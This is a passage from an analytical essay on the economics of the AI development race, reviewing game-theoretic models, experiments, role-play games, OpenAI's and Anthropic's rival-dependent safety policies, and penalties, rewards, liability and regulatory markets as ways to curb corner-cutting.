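Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, written two months later, presents the model described earlier in which firms can choose any speed. The safety threshold, the level of capability that safety research and institutions can handle, rises at a steady rate g, a fraction of the firms' top speed. Firms that pace move along with the threshold and face no risk, while firms that race move ahead of it and face risk. Each unit of a firm's progress raises its own profits at rate α and lowers its rival's at rate β.

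| Hazard of racing | With g = 0.5, α = 2, β = 1 | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| **Low**: below (1 − g)(α − β) | below 0.5 | racing only |
| **Middling**: between the two | 0.5 to 1 | racing or pacing |
| **High**: above (1 − g)α | above 1 | pacing only |

Racing adds 1 − g more capability than pacing in each unit of time. If both firms race, rivalry reduces the gain per unit of capability from α to α − β. When the hazard is below α − β, both firms are better off racing. A firm that slows down alone gives up the full α, so it will do so only if the hazard is high. When the hazard is intermediate, a firm's best choice depends on what its rival does.

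At the low level, the firms are in a deadlock rather than a prisoner's dilemma, because they do not want to slow down. Better information about each other would not change their behavior, so only harm to outsiders could justify a rule. The harm that the firms ignore could be very large, since a disaster in the model costs them only their profits.

Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain because firms give up less speed by keeping to the threshold. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.9, one boundary falls from 0.5 to 0.1 and the other from 1 to 0.2. In Gan's model, by contrast, labs respond to more safety work by racing faster. The results differ because each of Gan's labs fixes one research share for the whole takeoff, so it cannot respond to a rival's slowdown by slowing down itself.

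### What firms hide from each other

AI companies often use stronger models internally than the ones they sell. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a fixed delay between developing a capability and deploying it. The capability starts to affect profits and risk, and becomes visible to the rival, only when it is deployed. During the delay, a firm can race in secret. Its rival may race too once it finds out, but by then the first firm has a lead that the rival cannot close.

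Suppose the hazard is 0.9, in the middling range, and neither firm can ever see what the other is doing. The model's formulas then give these payoffs to a firm that keeps to one course forever:

| | Rival paces | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Pace** | 0.40 | 0.26 |
| **Race** | 0.42 | 0.34 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma because each firm does better by racing, whatever its rival does. If the firms could see each other's work immediately, the rival would respond to racing by racing too. A firm that broke away would then get 0.34 rather than 0.42, which is less than the 0.40 it would get if both held back. With the same profits and danger, the two firms can therefore be in either game, depending on what they can observe. Competition gives a firm a reason to race, and secrecy lets it do so before its rival can respond.

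Pacing can withstand more secrecy when the danger is greater. With a hazard of 0.7, it holds if the delay is at most about 14 per cent of the average time a race would last before a disaster. At 0.9, the limit is about 55 per cent. Above 1, pacing holds at any delay, though racing also remains an equilibrium.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from letting an outside evaluator such as METR track their internal research. The evaluator could report how capable a firm's models are without revealing how they work, which would be less drastic than the open publication in Gan's model.

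### When one rival thinks the risk is small

These results suggest that a regulator's task depends on the obstacle. If the main obstacle is secrecy, inspection may be enough. If each firm would hold back but doubts that the other will, a common starting date can help. If firms gain from racing even when everyone can see it, somebody has to impose a limit or reduce the reward for winning. Enforcement could produce restraint in all three cases, but it costs more than inspection and can also stop a race that is good for everyone.

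Both models by Fudenberg and Koh have only two firms in their main analysis, and both firms know the hazard and agree on it. Assurance is harder with more firms when observation is imperfect, as in the first section's stag hunt with ten developers.

Disagreement about the risk is a more serious problem, because transparency can't resolve it. Using the LessWrong payoffs, suppose one developer puts the risk of disaster at 20 per cent and its rival puts it at 5 per cent. If the first developer pauses, the rival expects to gain 5 by building and nothing by pausing. If the first developer builds, the rival expects to lose less by building too, so it builds in either case. The first developer can work this out. It then expects −18 if it builds and −26 if it pauses, so it also builds. Both would have preferred a joint pause to this outcome. Neither has lied or hidden anything, and an inspector could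 only confirm that the rival was building.

The firm that never stops in *Racing to Ruin* can represent such a rival, which is unconvinced rather than irrational. Trust then means confidence that the other side sees the same danger. It is hard to tell how far the heads of AI companies agree about that danger. According to *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, Sam Altman has called the chance of doom "not zero" and Hassabis has called it "probably non-negligible", but either phrase could mean 5 per cent or 20 per cent.

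A fine of more than 5 for building alone, or a payment of more than 5 for pausing, would keep the unconvinced rival to an agreement. The worried developer could afford the payment, since it expects to lose 18 in a race. Evidence that raised the rival's estimate above 10 per cent would make restraint possible without a fine or payment. But shared evidence could also lower the worried developer's estimate to 5 per cent. The stag hunt would then become a prisoner's dilemma, and an agreement that had rested on trust would need enforcement.

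## Evidence that racing makes developers cut corners

A developer that believes it is in a race may cut corners, whether or not the race is real. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) treat talk of a race as a source of risk separate from any real race, and they include corner-cutting among the dangers. They also saw signs of real competition, since industry research groups were already competing for a limited pool of talented people and countries such as China had announced ambitions to lead the world in AI.

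In the first section's stag hunt, talk of a race could do harm by itself. A company there does best to develop safely only if it thinks its rival is at least 75 per cent likely to do the same. If headlines about a race lower its estimate from 80 to 70 per cent, it does better to develop unsafely, even though the rival has changed nothing. In a prisoner's dilemma, the headlines would make no difference, because the company would develop unsafely anyway.

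To test the claim, researchers would have to keep the incentives the same and vary how they describe them. The most direct experiment on AI races so far described the incentives the same way to everyone.

### Players in a race

In that experiment, from July 2026, Fernández Domingos and Han told all their participants that they were running a company in a "technological race". They recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and paired them. In each round, both players chose at the same time between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. They could see each other's last choice, earnings, risk and position.

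The earnings in each round came from Han and colleagues' model, so a player always earned 1.4 units more by being unsafe, whatever the other player did. A race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each one, which gives an average of nine. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. A winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had been unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

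Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered their main predictions, recording them before they collected any data. They expected players to choose safe development more often when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent. They also expected players' attitudes to risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, to predict how they played. Neither prediction held. From the second round on, players in both groups chose unsafe development about 56 per cent of the time. A winner who chose it that often had about a one-in-three chance of a setback in the 60 per cent group and a one-in-two chance in the 90 per cent group.

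The rules may partly explain why the higher risk made no difference. The table gives a player's expected earnings in a nine-round race against a rival who is always safe.

| Unsafe rounds | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| **One** | 109 | 103 | 99 |
| **All nine** | 109 | 49 | 12 |

One unsafe round is enough to win the whole prize and carries little risk in any group, so the maximum risk has little effect on the temptation to take a first shortcut. It matters much more to someone who keeps taking shortcuts. The rules therefore explain one or two unsafe rounds better than unsafe choices in 56 per cent of rounds.

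The researchers added the group with a maximum risk of 10 per cent after seeing how people had played in the other two. Its members were unsafe 64 per cent of the time. This is significantly more than in either of the other groups in a simple comparison, but not in regressions that adjust for age, sex, nationality and attitude to risk. The groups differed in nationality from the start. People from South Africa made up 69 per cent of this group, compared with 23 per cent of the group with a maximum risk of 60 per cent and 43 per cent of the group with a maximum risk of 90 per cent. Lower risk may have made players bolder, but this is weak evidence for it.

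### Following a rival and falling behind

After their predictions failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 players. The table shows two of their regressions. A positive coefficient means unsafe development was more likely, and a coefficient of 0.7 roughly doubles the odds. The p-value is the probability of finding an association at least that strong if none existed.

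| | Each factor on its own | Factors allowed to interact |
|---|---|---|
| **Rival's last move was unsafe** | 0.83 (p < 0.001) | 0.61 (p = 0.002) |
| **Player's own last move was unsafe** | 0.01 (not significant) | −0.19 (not significant) |
| **Player's first move was unsafe** | 0.21 (p < 0.1) | 0.22 (p < 0.1) |
| **Each step ahead of the rival** | 0.07 (not significant) | −0.30 (p = 0.048) |

The rival's last move matters most. Its coefficient of 0.61 means that a player with a 50 per cent chance of acting unsafely after a rival's safe move would have about a 65 per cent chance after an unsafe one.

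The evidence on falling behind is much weaker, although the paper's title emphasizes it. The −0.30 coefficient applies only after a round in which both players were safe. If the player's own last move was unsafe and the rival's was safe, the coefficients add up to about +0.17, so players who were ahead were, if anything, more likely to be unsafe. Falling behind could still have a real effect that the regressions obscure. Players get ahead by being unsafe, so habitual risk-takers tend to be in front, and the regressions may not fully separate the effect of habit from that of position.

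These findings need more caution than preregistered ones. Testing a dozen associations in several regressions will often produce a p-value just under 0.05 by chance, and the result for falling behind could be such a case. The result for following a rival is too strong in these regressions to dismiss as chance. However, in a regression the researchers had planned beforehand, which allows for some pairs being less safe than others throughout, its coefficient drops to 0.28 and its p-value rises to 0.057. Part of the association therefore probably comes from lasting differences between pairs. Those differences could themselves have started with one player copying the other, so 0.28 may be too low.

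The rules also gave players who were behind a reason to be unsafe. Only a player who won or tied could suffer a setback, so someone who was sure to lose could collect the extra 1.4 units per round at no risk. A real company in second place still faces that risk, because its system can fail even if another company finishes first.

Most importantly, every player had a rival. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that they varied only the risk and kept the competition the same. Their experiment therefore can't show how often people would have been unsafe on their own, so it can't establish that racing caused the unsafe choices. They also cite earlier experiments on contests, in which people often took more risk when they were unlikely to win or when the winner took most of the reward, though the results varied with the rules. Those findings make it more plausible that falling behind leads people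 to take more risk. It is unclear whether this effect would carry over from strangers playing for £2 to the board of an AI company.

### Role-playing the race

People who know the AI industry have also played out the race in a game called Intelligence Rising. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, describe 43 games they ran between September 2020 and July 2024. Players usually formed four teams, two for governments and two for technology companies such as Microsoft and Tencent. In each turn, a team chose up to two policy actions and divided its research effort among projects, some of them safety projects. It could keep these choices secret. Teams had to complete a chain of research to develop advanced AI. When a team deployed it, a dice roll weighted by the safety work done usually determined whether it was safe.

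Company teams spent much of their time telling governments how important safety was, but those pursuing the most advanced AI tended to put off safety research until the very end, or tried to get governments to pay for it. In almost every game, the facilitator explicitly offered the deploying team a chance to wait because of safety concerns, but no team took it. In a few games, teams agreed to slow down or develop AI jointly, but usually at least one party with substantial research capacity secretly broke the agreement.

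This is more striking because one would expect the players to be more careful than average. Most games drew on groups already interested in AI strategy or AI risk, and at least 39 of the 43 included people who worked in the field or were training to. But they were playing roles, and players who think technology companies are reckless will portray them that way.

The game also pushed them in that direction. Its designers gave teams victory conditions, made AI progress faster than they expected it to be in reality, and had companies race ahead unless governments stepped in. Teams often reached the most advanced AI on the final turn, so they couldn't wait for a later one. The three facilitators had helped design the game. They wrote about it mainly from memory, with documentation forms for only 17 of the 43 games, and they give few counts. Some players chose restraint earlier in the game, and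 Gruetzemacher and colleagues say that pausing before the most advanced AI often led to better outcomes. The games can help identify how an agreement might fail, but they can't show how often real agreements would fail.

### OpenAI's clause about rivals

AI companies publish safety policies that set out which tests and safeguards a model needs. Some of these policies now depend on what rivals do.

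The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) allows the company to lower its requirements if another developer releases a system with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that a change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's, "in order to avoid a race to the bottom on safety". Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism.

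These conditions are stricter than the short version that critics quoted, but they do not rule out a race to the bottom. Suppose three companies have equally strong safeguards, and two of them have this clause. If the third drops most of its safeguards, the other two can weaken theirs until they are only slightly stricter, so the least careful company sets the standard for all three. The condition about overall risk may not prevent this, because once a dangerous model is on the market, each additional one may add little danger, and every company can make that argument about its own model.

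OpenAI made other changes at the same time that are harder to link to competition. For example, it stopped using this framework to track persuasion, the risk that people might use its models to manipulate others. OpenAI wrote that persuasion did not meet its definition of severe harm, which starts at thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It said it would address this risk through its usage rules instead.

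OpenAI also changed its testing, saying in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it now improved its models more often and had built automated tests to keep up. Every model covered by the policy goes through these tests, and an internal safety group decides whether a slower investigation by experts is needed. The Decoder noted that the update came shortly after reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. Frequent releases are one way to compete, so this fits the idea that racing leaves less time for safety work. But a good automated test can be quicker without being worse, and the policy doesn't show whether OpenAI's tests missed more problems.

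### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic is the clearest case of a company loosening a rule because of its rivals. Williams and Freund recount in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the company's earlier policy committed it to pause if it could not keep risk at an acceptable level. The October 2024 version repeated that Anthropic would not train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. The commitment applied regardless of what other companies did.

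In February 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaced this with a list of what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals and a list of what it thinks the whole industry should do, which it "cannot commit to following" alone. The company described a collective action problem, in which if it paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research on the latest systems.

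An appendix contains promises that depend on what competitors do. They mostly concern "highly capable" models, defined for now as models that could compress two years of AI progress into one.

| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|
| It has such a model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no rival will soon | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, unless it stops believing that it has a significant lead |
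| There is strong evidence that every rival with such a model, or close to one, has contained the risk | Match or exceed their safety, and delay if necessary |
| A rival has a much better safeguard that would cost Anthropic no more | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

The table leaves out a close race in which at least one rival is careless. The models in earlier sections predict the most corner-cutting in that case, and a developer would also lose the most there by keeping a promise to delay. The second promise resembles the stag hunt, since Anthropic would hold back if it had good evidence that every rival with a comparable model was doing the same. One secretive rival could therefore be enough to release Anthropic from the promise.

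When Anthropic (2026) announced the change, it gave reasons besides competition, including a political climate hostile to regulation and tests that could not settle whether a model was dangerous. It also said that some safeguards it would need later, such as protection against the most capable foreign intelligence services, might be impossible for one company to build alone. Executives emphasized competition more when they spoke to the press. According to Semafor, one said that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", and Firstpost quoted a company statement about "heightened competition". Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thought that blaming competitive pressure was an oversimplification but not wrong.

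The new policy did add some requirements. Anthropic now has to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months and, in some cases, let outsiders review the report. In April 2026, Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit. This is weaker than what it gave up, because it also leaves Anthropic free to carry on.

Earlier revisions show that rules can loosen for other reasons. In October 2024, Anthropic extended the interval between full rounds of testing from three months to six, after finishing one round three days late. It argued that the shorter interval led to rushed work. In May 2025, the month it first applied its security standard to a model, it narrowed the standard to exclude attacks by sophisticated insiders. The timing might suggest that Anthropic weakened a standard it wasn't going to meet, but it doesn't show that a rival influenced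 the decision.

### Cases of restraint

Companies have also taken precautions that no rival forced on them. In May 2025, Anthropic added stronger protection against the misuse of its models for biological weapons, although it could not tell whether they had become capable enough to require it. Anthropic says the cost was reasonable. It also says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of its first one in 2023, which it calls a "race to the top". If so, competition for a good reputation can spread precautions as well as erode them, at least while they cost little.

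Restraint became more expensive in September 2026, when the heads of the leading American labs called for slower development. In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, a Council on Foreign Relations interview, Connor Martin points out that Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to go public at valuations above a trillion dollars. Sam Altman said that safety concerns would delay OpenAI's offering, and the shares of AI companies fell that week. Postponing an offering of that size is a stronger signal than a speech, but it only delays raising money, and OpenAI could keep developing its models in the meantime.

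A company could go further and keep a finished model off the market. If it did so for safety, it would be giving up sales that a rival could take, which would be surprising in a simple race to the bottom. But a company can also hold back a model because it costs too much to run, or because it doesn't want competitors to study it. An unreleased model can still help its developer build the next one, so in the terms of Fudenberg and Koh's model, a company that delays deployment may be racing where its rival can't see it. An unreleased AI model can also be dangerous inside the company. Anthropic requires its risk reports to cover internal models that could pose significant risks beyond those of its public ones.

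### What the companies' conduct can show about cause

Two leading rivals have written policies in which their own safety standards depend on what other developers do. This is good evidence that they consider competition when making decisions about safety, and it is more direct than the evidence from the experiment or the games. It doesn't show how much less safety work they do as a result, because a company can loosen a written rule without changing its practice, or cut its testing without changing the rule.

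The reasons that companies give are also hard to take at face value. A company looks better if it blames reckless rivals for a broken promise than if it admits that the promise had become inconvenient. Anthropic cited several pressures that grew over the same period, so we can't tell whether its pledge would have survived if one of them had been absent. The company also wrote that the situation it feared, in which it paused while less careful developers pressed on, had "not yet arisen". It changed its policy because it expected that situation. This is close to what Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh warned about, although the competition was real.

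Published policies also give a misleading picture of which developers are careful. A developer that never promised to pause can't publicly break that promise, so it looks more consistent than Anthropic even though it has committed to less.

Better evidence would come from comparing the dates of rivals' releases with records of how long each company tested each model and what it skipped. If testing shrank when a rival was about to launch and returned to normal at other times, competition would be the most likely cause. A steady decline regardless of what rivals did would more likely be due to better tools or impatience. Companies probably have most of these records already, and a regulator could ask for them without first deciding whether the race needs to slow down.

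## Penalties, rewards and monitoring: how they work and how they overshoot

In a short race, the first to finish takes the prize, so a measure achieves little unless it changes the order of finishing. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2021), in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, therefore study penalties and rewards that act on speed, using the short race from earlier sections with a speed advantage of 1.5. In their model, which has no government, developers penalise a careless rival, for example by reporting it to the authorities or refusing to work with it, or help a careful one by sharing staff and knowledge.

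A punisher is a developer that always takes precautions. Once it sees its rival skip them, it slows the rival from s to s − s_β for the rest of the race, which also slows the punisher from 1 to 1 − s_α. Two punishers both take precautions, so neither punishes the other and they split the prize.

Suppose the unsafe rival still finishes first. Counting in half-prizes, as before, a punisher gets one against its own type and nothing against an unsafe rival. An unsafe developer gets s(1 − p_r) against its own type. Against a punisher it takes the whole prize, but more slowly, which is worth 2(s − s_β)(1 − p_r). Punishers are risk-dominant when 1 > (1 − p_r)(3s − 2s_β), which gives

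**p_r > 1 − 1/(3s − 2s_β).**

With no penalty, the threshold is 0.78, the same as in ordinary competition. If the penalty stops the rival completely, s_β equals s and the threshold falls to 1 − 1/s, or 0.33. This equals the group threshold, so punishers beat unsafe developers throughout the dilemma zone.

Han and colleagues derive this result for penalties that reduce the punisher's speed by as much as the rival's. If a punisher stops its rival, it stops too, and neither finishes. The penalty still works because a safe developer with an unsafe rival has already lost the prize and gives up almost nothing by slowing down. In most social dilemmas, by contrast, punishment helps only if the punisher loses little by it.

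However, unsafe development does not disappear for good. When everyone is safe, punishers earn the same as ordinary safe developers, so ordinary safe developers can replace them by chance. Unsafe developers can then take over again, until punishers return.

### When the penalty is too good

A cheap penalty can slow the rival so much that the punisher finishes first and takes the whole prize. Punishers then score 1 + 2(1 − s_α), and unsafe developers score only the s(1 − p_r) they get from each other. This changes the threshold to

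**p_r > 1 − (3 − 2s_α)/s.**

With a speed advantage of 1.5, punishers win at any setback risk, even zero, if punishing costs them 0.75 or less. The table leaves out market earnings, which are small in a short race. The table's last two rows follow from the general payoffs in the paper's appendix.

| Speed the unsafe rival loses | Speed the punisher loses | Punishers beat unsafe developers at a risk |
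|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | above 0.78 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | above 0.71 |
| 1 | 1 | above 0.60 |
| 1.5 (stopped) | 1.5 | above 0.33 |
| 1.5 (stopped) | 0.9 | above 0.20 |
| 1.5 (stopped) | 0.5 | of any size |

The last two penalties extend into the innovation zone, where a population of punishers is worse off in the model. Punishers spread anyway, because each one that meets an unsafe rival wins the prize. A penalty that sets the punisher back only a little is therefore also a way to beat a competitor. Han and colleagues mention that a company might slow a rival with a cyberattack purely to get ahead, but the punishers in their model act only against unsafe developers.

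A penalty that takes little from the punisher is also hard to set at the right strength. If the punisher loses nothing by punishing, taking slightly less than 0.5 from the rival's speed lowers the threshold only to 0.71, while taking slightly more puts the punisher ahead and lowers the threshold to zero.

This overshoot matters only if the innovation zone exists, which depends on how much getting the prize sooner is worth, as an earlier section showed.

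### Why rewards are gentler and weaker

A rewarder also always develops safely. It raises a safe rival's speed by s_β and loses s_α of its own. Two rewarders help each other, so both move at 1 + s_β − s_α, and they are risk-dominant over unsafe developers when

**p_r > 1 − (1 + s_β − s_α)/(3s).**

A reward that slows the giver as much as it speeds up the recipient leaves the threshold at 0.78. Lowering the threshold to 0.33 would require a net speed gain of 2, so two rewarders would move three times as fast as ordinary safe developers.

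Unlike punishers, rewarders can be exploited by ordinary safe developers, who accept the help, give none back and win the whole prize. Rewarders therefore lose to ordinary safe developers, who lose to unsafe ones whenever the risk is below 0.78. In the innovation zone, this brings the population back to unsafe development, so rewards do not overshoot, but in the dilemma zone it undoes much of their benefit.

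Rewards reduce unsafe development more than penalties do only when the rewards are large and the rewarder gives up little speed relative to what its rival gains. In one example, at a risk of 0.75, a rewarder gives up 1.5 units of speed to give its rival 3. That would make the rival four times as fast as normal, and it is hard to imagine a real company doing this for a competitor. When the population can contain both punishers and rewarders, the punishers displace the rewarders, and the results are much the same as with penalties alone.

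| Zone | No rule | Penalty | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Innovation** (risk below 0.33) | Unsafe development, which the model counts as best | Little change if the penalty is weak or costly; too much caution if it is strong and cheap | Unsafe development continues |
| **Dilemma** (0.33 to 0.78) | Unsafe development, although safety would be better for all | Less unsafe development, even if the penalty is inefficient | A clear improvement only if the reward is large and cheap |
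| **Compliance** (above 0.78) | Safe development | No change | No change |

Han and colleagues conclude that rewards are the safer choice when nobody knows how risky a technology is, and that penalties are better when the risk is known to be high, as with new aircraft or medical products. Their argument for rewards covers only the risk of over-regulation. A weak reward avoids that risk, but it may leave a dangerous race almost unchanged.

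### Which real instruments change speed?

Unlike the developers in this model, a government is not in the race, so it has no speed to lose and nobody can overtake it after accepting its help. The calculations below add a government to the model.

A government could give safe developers access to shared computing power. If this makes them slightly more than 50 per cent faster, they beat unsafe rivals to the prize, and safe development wins at any level of risk. Safe developers also benefit, because they move as fast as unsafe ones without the danger. However, the government may be spending public money on speed that is not worth it. Offering the computing power to all developers would leave the unsafe ones' advantage unchanged.

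A subsidy that only pays for precautions does little in a short race, because precautions cost 1 per round while half the prize is worth 50. Safety research that makes precautions quicker has more effect, but it does not necessarily shrink the dilemma. If it cuts the speed advantage from 1.5 to 1.2, the competition threshold falls from 0.78 to 0.72 and the group threshold from 0.33 to 0.17. Safety is then the better choice for more technologies, but competition still does not lead to it for most of them.

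Licences act on speed most directly. If a company can't launch a product until it has shown that it took the precautions, it saves no time by skipping them. This also holds in the innovation zone, so requiring a licence for every product will overshoot wherever shortcuts would have been worthwhile. An audit slows a company only if somebody can hold back a release based on the result. Otherwise, it provides information, which can be enough in a stag hunt but not in a prisoner's dilemma.

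A fine doesn't slow a company down unless it is large enough to cut the research budget. Losing a round's sales hardly deters anyone in a short race, so a fine based on current sales may be too small to matter. At a setback risk of 0.6, unsafe development scores 60 + 30 and safe development scores 50, so a fine has to take more than 20 per round from each unsafe developer to make safe development score higher. That is five times the entire market, or about 13 per cent of the prize over the whole race.

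If every unsafe developer paid it, a fine of one third of the prize would be just enough to remove the dilemma zone. A larger fine would start to suppress risks that the model counts as worth taking. Unlike a slowdown that is easy to impose, a fine can be raised gradually to the right level, but only by a regulator who knows roughly what the prize is worth.

### Making developers pay for the harm

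Fines depend on what a developer did, while liability makes the developer pay afterwards for the damage. A Pigouvian tax, an idea of the economist Arthur Pigou, charges the developer in advance for the harm it is expected to cause others. Under liability or a Pigouvian tax, a developer can still take a risk if the gain is larger than the harm, so in principle the regulator does not have to work out which zone a technology is in.

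In the earlier illustration, a disaster in a short race destroyed the prize B and cost outsiders D. Suppose unsafe developers now pay for the outsiders' loss in full, and two who tie split the bill. The group threshold stays at (s − 1)B/(sB + D), and the competition threshold becomes

**p_r > (s − 1/3)B/(sB + D).**

With a speed advantage of 1.5, the dilemma zone shrinks as follows:

| Outsiders' loss in a disaster | Dilemma zone without payment | Dilemma zone with full payment |
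|---|---|---|
| As much as the prize | 0.20 to 0.78 | 0.20 to 0.47 |
| Ten times the prize | 0.04 to 0.78 | 0.04 to 0.10 |

A tax on external harm never overshoots, because the competition threshold always stays above the group threshold. A gap remains between them because the tax covers outsiders' losses but omits the loss to a careful rival when an unsafe developer takes the prize. The tax therefore leaves part of the race in place, and that part is largest when outsiders have little at stake.

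*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* applies liability to a catastrophe that also ruins the rival. In the earlier example, with a prize of 10, a deployment cost of 1 and a 20 per cent chance of a catastrophe costing each developer 100, going first was better by 7. A liability of more than 35 for whoever deploys would make going first the worse choice.

The paper sets the liability at twice one developer's loss, which is 200 here and equals what the two lose together. Without liability, a developer would go first for any prize above 1.25. The liability raises that threshold to 51.25, the point at which deployment becomes worthwhile for the pair, so it stops deployments that would leave the two worse off overall and allows those that would benefit them.

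The same paper considers making the winner share the prize, as in a windfall clause, which commits a company to giving away part of any extraordinary profits. In the example, a developer no longer gains by going first if the loser receives about 44 per cent of the prize. Sharing can also overshoot, because at 50 per cent each developer would rather let the other pay the cost of deployment, even if the system were certain to be safe.

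An obvious weakness of liability is that nobody can collect damages after a catastrophe that destroys everyone. Bankruptcy limits liability even for smaller disasters, because a company can't lose more than it has. In the example, a company with less than 35 to lose would go ahead however large its official liability. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* argues that liability still deters developers beforehand. A developer can't know whether a failure would be survivable, so the prospect of paying for a smaller disaster also discourages it from risking the largest one. That holds only if smaller disasters are likely and expensive enough to deter a company by themselves.

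### A voluntary tax

Liability also needs an authority with power over every developer, and no such authority exists internationally. In *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, Kapelko (2026) proposes a mechanism meant to work without one, in which an intermediary would arrange deals between AI companies to share computing power, data or research. Companies find such deals hard to make alone because they must identify what each could usefully share, agree on who owns the results and check that the other side complies. The intermediary would charge a fee for each deal and spend it on safety research. A company that bypassed the intermediary would lose access to later deals.

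The deals bring powerful AI closer, so the fee is meant to equal the expected harm from that acceleration. It is the product of the safety lost for each year of research that a deal cuts short, the number of years cut short, and the cost of a catastrophe.

The fee on a deal can exceed what the companies gain from it. Suppose two years of safety research give a 63 per cent chance that a system is safe. Two equal companies each grow in value by 50 per cent a year, and a deal would make each worth 5 per cent more. By Kapelko's formula, the deal brings deployment forward by 0.2 years and lowers the chance of safety by about 3.7 percentage points. The fee is therefore about 3.7 per cent of the cost of a catastrophe, while the companies' combined gain is 10 per cent of what one of them is worth. They will pay only if a catastrophe would cost less than about 2.7 times the value of one company.

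Changing the size of a deal doesn't help, because the fee and the gain change in proportion. Kapelko expects the gain to exceed "any reasonable fee". But for companies worth a trillion dollars each, any catastrophe costing more than about $2.7 trillion would push the correct fee above the gain. Companies would then make no deals, the scheme would raise no money for safety research, and the race would go on as before. A lower fee would attract the companies, but it would subsidise the acceleration that the scheme is supposed to charge for.

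Kapelko more openly acknowledges that research funded as safety work can also make AI more capable. If too much of it does, the fund never catches up with the race, however many deals the intermediary arranges. In the stricter version of the model, any such leakage makes expansion counterproductive beyond some point. The proposal would fund only projects with little measured connection to capability, but there is no agreed way to judge this for some research, such as work on how AI models function internally. Government AI programmes could also ignore a voluntary scheme, and a sudden breakthrough could come before the fund had achieved much.

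### Who watches the regulator?

All these measures need somebody competent to carry them out. Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield propose a regulatory market, in which the government sets safety targets and every AI company has to hire a licensed private regulator to check that it meets them. Competition is supposed to make these regulators inventive. *Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) examines how the government should pay them.

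In their model, a thorough regulator catches an unsafe company 60 per cent of the time and cuts its speed to half that of a safe company. A lax regulator catches nobody but costs 1 unit less. Companies can see which kind they face before deciding whether to take precautions. The government can pay regulators a bounty for each unsafe company they catch. Or it can pay every regulator in advance and take the money back from those that miss an unsafe company, which Bova and colleagues call a vigilant incentive. With payments of 1.2, the regulators earn the following.

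| What companies do | Bounty: thorough | Bounty: lax | Vigilant: thorough | Vigilant: lax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take precautions only if the regulator is thorough | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Never take precautions | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Always take precautions | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |

The first row matters most in the dilemma zone. A thorough regulator deters the companies it checks, so it catches nobody and earns no bounty. Regulators then become lax, and companies go back to cutting corners. The bounty in this example is also too small to cover the cost of thorough checks, even when every company is unsafe. A larger bounty could cover that cost, but regulators would still have nothing to collect once they had deterred the companies.

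Vigilant incentives reward the deterrence itself. They don't work perfectly, because regulators can become lax once companies habitually take precautions, as the last row shows. The payment has to be above 1 to make thorough checks worthwhile. Above about 2.8, regulators would stay thorough even when their checks deterred nobody, and would keep slowing down companies in the innovation zone.

Between those limits, private regulators stop checking where they can't change what companies do, which Bova and colleagues regard as a safeguard against over-regulation. In their comparison, a government agency with the same detection rate eliminates the dilemma zone but causes large welfare losses outside it, because it never stops checking.

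That safeguard depends on whether companies can be deterred, not on whether their shortcuts are harmless. In the basic model, the shortcuts that are hardest to deter also tend to be the least harmful, because a high setback risk makes shortcuts both worse for the group and easier to deter. But companies don't bear external harm, so it doesn't make them easier to deter, and private regulators may give up on a technology that is very dangerous to the public. Bova and colleagues find that over-regulation stops being an important concern once external harm is large enough, and that higher payments and more detection are then justified.

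One of their illustrations shows how much the conclusion depends on the welfare measure. They suppose that large language models carry around a 50 per cent risk of disaster and that skipping precautions makes development four times as fast. The group threshold is then 0.75, which is above the assumed risk, so they expect a regulatory market to bring mainly over-regulation. Few people would accept a 50 per cent chance of disaster in exchange for faster development if the disaster also harmed people outside the company.

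Vigilant incentives also require the government to discover what the private regulators missed, and the payoffs are calculated as if it always does. With a payment of 1.2, thorough checks are worthwhile only if the government discovers more than 83 per cent of the misses. A government able to do that already has much of the expertise it hoped to buy. Companies may also pay regulators more for a favourable verdict than the government pays for an honest one. Bova and colleagues think having many regulators makes such capture harder, but they do not model it.

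### Users who pay attention

The public can also put pressure on regulators. *Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) models users who decide whether to adopt an AI product, developers who decide whether to comply with the rules, and regulators who decide whether to enforce them. A regulator receives funding of 4 whenever a user adopts a product, and enforcement costs it 0.5 in the main example.

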